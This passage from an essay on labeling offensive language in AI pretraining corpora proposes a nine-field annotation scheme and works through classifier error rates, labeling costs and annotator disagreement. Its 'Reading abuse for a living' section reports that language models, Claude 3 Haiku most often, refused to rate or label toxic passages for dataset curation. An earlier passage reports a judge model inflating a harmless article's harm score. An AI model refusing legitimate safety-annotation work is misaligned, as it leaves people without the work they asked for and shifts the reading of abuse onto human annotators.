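According to the study, most of the smaller model's false alarms were "reporting" pages, which quote a hateful statement without justifying it. The experts' test set had only 43 pages that were toxic for hate and violence, so its percentages are rough. Still, a labeled corpus most needs accurate labels for the pages that both systems confused.

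Giving a whole page one label may cause part of the difficulty, because a news report can contain both an attack and the victim's reply.

### Nine fields for an offensive word

A fuller scheme would separate the questions that a toxicity score combines. Suppose a corpus contains this invented report from a 1912 American newspaper. SLUR stands for a slur for GROUP, and OLDNAME stands for a name for them that newspapers used routinely then and that is offensive now.

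"The mill took on forty OLDNAME hands on Monday. 'I will not work beside a SLUR,' said one of the spinners, and eleven others walked out with him."

| Field | SLUR | OLDNAME |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One word, linked to its dictionary sense, its passage and its document | The same |
| Target group | GROUP | GROUP |
| Use or mention | The spinner uses it; the newspaper quotes it | The newspaper uses it |
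| Speaker's relation to the group | Spinner: outsider, judging from the remark. Reporter: unknown | Reporter: unknown |
| Intent | Spinner: contempt. Reporter: to explain the walkout | To say whom the mill hired |
| Effect | Offensive in 1912 and now | Offensive now; GROUP's view in 1912 unknown |
| Period | 1912, from the newspaper's date | The same |
| Confidence | High for use and mention, moderate for intent | High for the effect now, low for the effect in 1912 |
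| Source of the label | A named model and version, checked by two readers, one from GROUP | The same model, unchecked |

Existing labels would capture little of this. RedPajama-V2 would count one banned word if SLUR is on Shutterstock's list. On PleIAs' scale the passage would probably score 0 for racial discrimination, because it reports prejudice without promoting it. *Towards Safer Pretraining*'s system should label the passage topical, though it makes mistakes on this type of page.

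The unit of annotation matters because some facts apply to a word sense, and others to a passage or a whole document. A definition of SLUR applies wherever the word has that sense, so it belongs in a shared vocabulary like that of DE-BIAS. Whether someone is using the word as an attack depends on the passage, and the date usually comes from the document. If each occurrence links to the vocabulary, editors can correct the definition for all of them by revising one entry.

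A quotation has at least two speakers, so a scheme that records only one would omit either the person quoted or the person quoting them. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 23.6 billion documents, is a useful precedent. Its 12 labels cover matters such as subject and reasoning depth, not offensiveness, but each category allows a second label where two fit and lets the classifier abstain. Abstaining is especially important when labeling the speaker's relation to the group an offensive term refers to. A guess about a living writer's ethnicity or sexuality could be wrong and invasive, so "unknown" should be the default unless the text makes the relation clear.

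Intent and effect need separate fields, just as Dictionary.com uses "disparaging" for intent and "offensive" for effect. The reporter who wrote OLDNAME may have meant no insult, and a model that learned only about intent would keep using the word. The entry for 1912 also shouldn't assume that nobody minded the word then, as Merriam-Webster's editors once assumed about a slur.

The labels would be best stored in a separate file that gives each labeled word's position in the text. The original then stays intact for historians, and a developer can turn the same labels into tags, masks or reflections, or ignore them.

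### What the errors would do to 500 million documents

Deletion and labeling both suffer when a classifier is inaccurate. The audit of SafeLM's classifier by Minder and colleagues, in which Claude confirmed only 2.7% of 975 supposedly severe documents and rated 61% harmless, provides a way to compare them. Consider a corpus of 500 million documents, about the size of theirs, and make three assumptions:

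- The classifier scores 1.0% of the documents as severe, as it did in their source collection after removing duplicates.
- The 975 documents are typical of everything that it scores as severe.
- Claude's ratings are correct.

The classifier would then mark 5 million documents as severe. The table shows what would happen to them if the developer deleted them all or labeled them all "severe".

| Claude's rating | Documents | If deleted | If labeled |
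|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 135,000 | Gone, as intended | Kept with the right label |
| In between | About 1.8 million | Gone, though less harmful than scored | Kept with too strong a label |
| Harmless | About 3.05 million | Lost by mistake | Kept with a false label |

The deletion policy therefore removes about 23 harmless documents for every severe one. The audit confirmed only about 26 documents as severe, so with sampling error the total could be between about 90,000 and 195,000. Even at the higher figure, the policy would remove more than 15 harmless documents for every severe one.

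At an average of 1,000 tokens each, the harmless documents contain about 3 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the corpus. A general test of ability would probably not detect a loss that small. But the mistakes are spread unevenly and include source code and chemical safety sheets, so a model could lose a noticeable part of a narrow subject while its average score hardly changed.

Labeling keeps those documents, but if 97% of the "severe" labels are wrong, steering a model away from the label also steers it away from code and safety sheets. The developer can still repair the labels by checking the 5 million flagged documents with a better model.

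Such a high rate of false alarms is less surprising than it looks. The share of flagged documents that are really severe, called the classifier's precision, is

precision = (r × b) / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the share of all documents that are severe, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of the other documents that it flags by mistake. In this example, r × b is 0.027% and f is about 0.97%. The classifier correctly leaves alone 99% of the documents that aren't severe, but severe documents are so rare that the remaining 1% far outnumber them.

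The developers' preference for false alarms over missed harm also plays a part. Maini and colleagues trained their larger classifiers to weight errors on unsafe pages up to 100 times as heavily as errors on safe ones. At the maximum weight, a simplified classifier with only two answers does best to answer "unsafe" whenever the chance that a page is unsafe exceeds about 1%. The language models they tried as judges also tended toward false alarms. One gave a student's article about motorized sunglasses a harm score of 4, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure", because the article joked about a glowing ball in the sky. The team chose a different model for the final scores.

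Minder and colleagues used a lower threshold, treating every score of 3 or more as harmful, which would flag far more documents, 23.5 million of the 500 million. About 13.5 million of these would have a score of exactly 3, and in the audit, Claude gave 85% of such documents a lower score. At that rate, about 11.5 million documents would be flagged by mistake. They accepted this because a harmless document would only get a reflection, which could treat it as harmless. A filter with the same threshold would delete the document.

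The audit covered only documents that scored at least 3, so nobody knows how many severe ones scored lower. If one in a thousand unflagged documents were severe, the corpus would contain about 477,000 of them, more than three times as many as the classifier found. Neither labeling nor deleting flagged documents would affect them. An audit therefore has to include a large random sample of unflagged text. At that rate, checkers would need to read 10,000 documents to find about ten severe ones.

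Developers could publish the results with the corpus. Maini and colleagues propose a "Data Safety Report Card", which shows how a corpus's safety scores are distributed and how often it contains phrases linked to various harms. For offensive language, a report card should also give the labels' error rates on African American Language, reclaimed slurs and quotations, so that a developer could see where the labels are least reliable before training on them.

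### What labeling costs

Software can now label an entire corpus at a reasonable price. Minder and colleagues scored 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). More detailed labels take longer. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to give each document 18 labels, including a five-level safety rating and a flag for personal information. They have published labels for more than 3 billion documents.

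The table compares the cost of several kinds of label. The teams used different chips and documents of different lengths, so only large differences are meaningful. The first figure assumes 1,000 tokens per document.

| Labels | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|
| One safety score, by SafeLM's classifier | About 0.5 |
| Five harm scores, by Celadon | 0.8 |
| Twelve subject and quality labels, in *Essential-Web v1.0* | 3.8 |
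| Eighteen labels, by Idahl and colleagues' largest model | 10.3 |
| Five harm scores, by Llama 3.1 | 34 |
| A written reflection, by Minder and colleagues' chosen model | 253 |

Writing reflections for 51.4 million documents took Minder and colleagues about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as pretraining their largest model. That ratio would be much lower for a commercial model, which takes far more computing to train, and later models can reuse the reflections. Training on the reflections takes little extra computing, since they add only 0.55% to the text.

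The nine-field scheme would probably take less compute than a reflection and more than Idahl and colleagues' labels, because it requires careful reading but only short answers. If it took as much as a reflection, annotating 500 million documents would require about 127,000 GPU-hours. A developer could avoid most of that by applying the scheme only to pages that contain a listed word. If these made up 8% of the corpus, as they did of the pages that passed C4's other filters, the total would fall to about 10,000 GPU-hours. But this would miss abuse that uses ordinary words, so a lightweight classifier would have to pick out more pages.

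PleIAs uses a similar arrangement. Celadon scores every document, and a larger model, Llama 3.1, rechecks only the ones Celadon flags. At the speeds Arnett and colleagues report, scoring 500 million documents with Celadon would take about 420 GPU-hours, and rechecking 5 million of them with Llama would take another 170. Running Llama on all 500 million would take about 17,000.

People can check only a small sample, since reading 500 million documents at one minute each would keep more than 4,000 people busy for a year. Most projects have used far fewer human judgments than even a good sample would seem to need. Arnett and colleagues based their scores on human ratings of 15 passages, and Minder and colleagues had six team members review 83 reflections. Idahl and colleagues compared their models with Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents, so their results show agreement with a stronger model, not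 with people. Computing is cheap enough that the main shortage is of human judgments to test the results against.

### Annotators who disagree

When annotators disagree, most projects settle on one answer. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, two experts labeled pages independently, then discussed their differences and refined the guidelines. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Minder and colleagues' reviewers could also discuss one another's ratings, and the team treated the discussion as more authoritative than an individual review.

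Discussion among annotators helps when someone has misread a passage or the instructions are vague, but it can do harm when they actually disagree, as they often do about offensive language. For instance, the native speakers who rated African American Language for Deas and colleagues barely agreed on what was appropriate.

Suppose five people rate a remark that contains a slur. The two raters from the targeted group find it offensive, and the three outsiders don't. A majority vote labels the remark harmless. An average score of 0.4 out of 1 preserves some of the disagreement but suggests mild offense, even though both raters from the targeted group objected. Recording "two of two members, none of three outsiders" preserves the difference between the groups. A developer could then give more weight to members' ratings, or train the model to report that people disagree.

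Individual ratings that link a rater's opinions on slurs to their race or sexuality are sensitive, so raters should be free to withhold these personal details, and the published file should use broad categories. Two people are too few to represent a group. With more raters per group, the file might show that older and younger members disagree, which an average would hide.

### Who writes the guidelines

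A community can influence the labels more by helping to write the guidelines than by rating finished examples. The guidelines determine, for instance, whether the scheme has a label for reclaimed slurs. If it doesn't, a rater who recognizes one has nowhere to record it. *Dolma* acknowledges that definitions of toxicity vary with the social identities of the people who build a dataset.

Members of the group should also be able to contest labels after publication. Readers did this by writing to Merriam-Webster, but only because the dictionary's labels were published. Most training corpora are secret. A company that won't publish its corpus could publish its list of offensive terms, with the labels and the reasons for them, and correct an entry when someone shows that it is wrong.

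Consulting a community has limits. No organization speaks for everyone in a group, and the people with time to take part may not be typical. It's also unfair to ask the targets of abuse to read large amounts of it, especially without pay.

### Reading abuse for a living

Arnett and colleagues say that toxic text is taxing to work with and that using a language model spares people from reading it but is less accurate. They also couldn't afford to have people check all the labels. But people still have to read some of the text, because models sometimes refuse to label it. Of the three models that Arnett and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to refuse to rate a passage. Idahl and colleagues also found that the commercial models they used sometimes refused to label problematic documents, and they labeled a small number of these by hand. The documents that models refuse are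 likely to include the worst ones, so the people who label them may read mostly those.

A project can reduce the strain on annotators by mixing in harmless text, which a good audit needs anyway. It can also limit how long they work on abusive material, let them skip passages without losing pay, and show them only the passage to be labeled when the rest of the document doesn't help them label it.

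### Old texts and other languages

A classifier trained on modern comments can misclassify older writing. Arnett and colleagues tried one on Common Corpus and found that it reacted to capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists can also flag harmless uses. In one set of old newspapers, a word on Shutterstock's list always referred to female dogs or other animals. Scanning errors can hide a slur or create one by changing a letter.

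A label should record when the text appeared and when someone judged it. If OLDNAME becomes acceptable again or the group adopts another name, editors can find every label that predates the change. Without both dates, a model might misclassify a 1912 writer's polite use of the word as a slur, or present the word as still polite today.

Translating a list of English slurs won't work for most languages, because a word's nearest equivalent may be harmless, and many slurs have no equivalent. A word's offensiveness can also differ between countries that share a language. Celadon covers nine languages, all European, and *Common Corpus* warns that it may not work on web pages without adaptation. Idahl and colleagues' models cover 57 languages, but their published labels cover only English and 14 other European languages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* deals only with English and notes that it doesn't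 account for what particular cultures find disrespectful.

Labeling is more valuable in languages with little text online, because deleting even a few thousand pages could remove much of what exists. It is also harder, because there may be no classifier for the language. *GlotCC* includes a flag for pornographic keywords, but its list consists mostly of Chinese terms. A page in another language may lack the flag only because the list doesn't cover that language. Such a page should be labeled "not assessed" rather than "harmless".

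The language of a warning also matters. Arnett and colleagues translated their instructions so that the model would write each warning in the language of the passage. Otherwise, a model for Polish speakers would have learned from abusive passages in Polish with warnings in English.

### Text that can't stay

A labeled corpus needs a procedure for deleting text that the developer may not lawfully keep, regardless of how that text is labeled. Sexual material involving children is the clearest case, and courts or regulators can also order a company to erase someone's personal data.

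Masking part of a document is sometimes enough. *Dolma* describes masking email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in documents that contain five or fewer, and removing documents that contain more. Masking affected 0.02% of web documents and removal 0.001%. In a corpus of 500 million documents, that would be 100,000 masked and 5,000 removed. In small test models, masking and removal led to the same performance. A court might likewise accept masking a name in an old news report, which would leave the rest of the report, including any slur it quotes, available for training.

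Each deletion should leave a record of the document's identifier, the reason and the date, but not the text. Auditors could then check whether a company was using legal grounds to remove material that was merely embarrassing. Deleting a document from the corpus doesn't undo its effect on models already trained on it.

Publishing the labels also carries a risk, because a file that marks the most hateful passages in a corpus helps anyone who wants to train a model on them. Arnett and colleagues released their scored passages knowing this, and argue that openness does more good than harm. A more cautious developer could publish the vocabulary and error rates, but give the positions of the worst passages only to researchers who apply for them.
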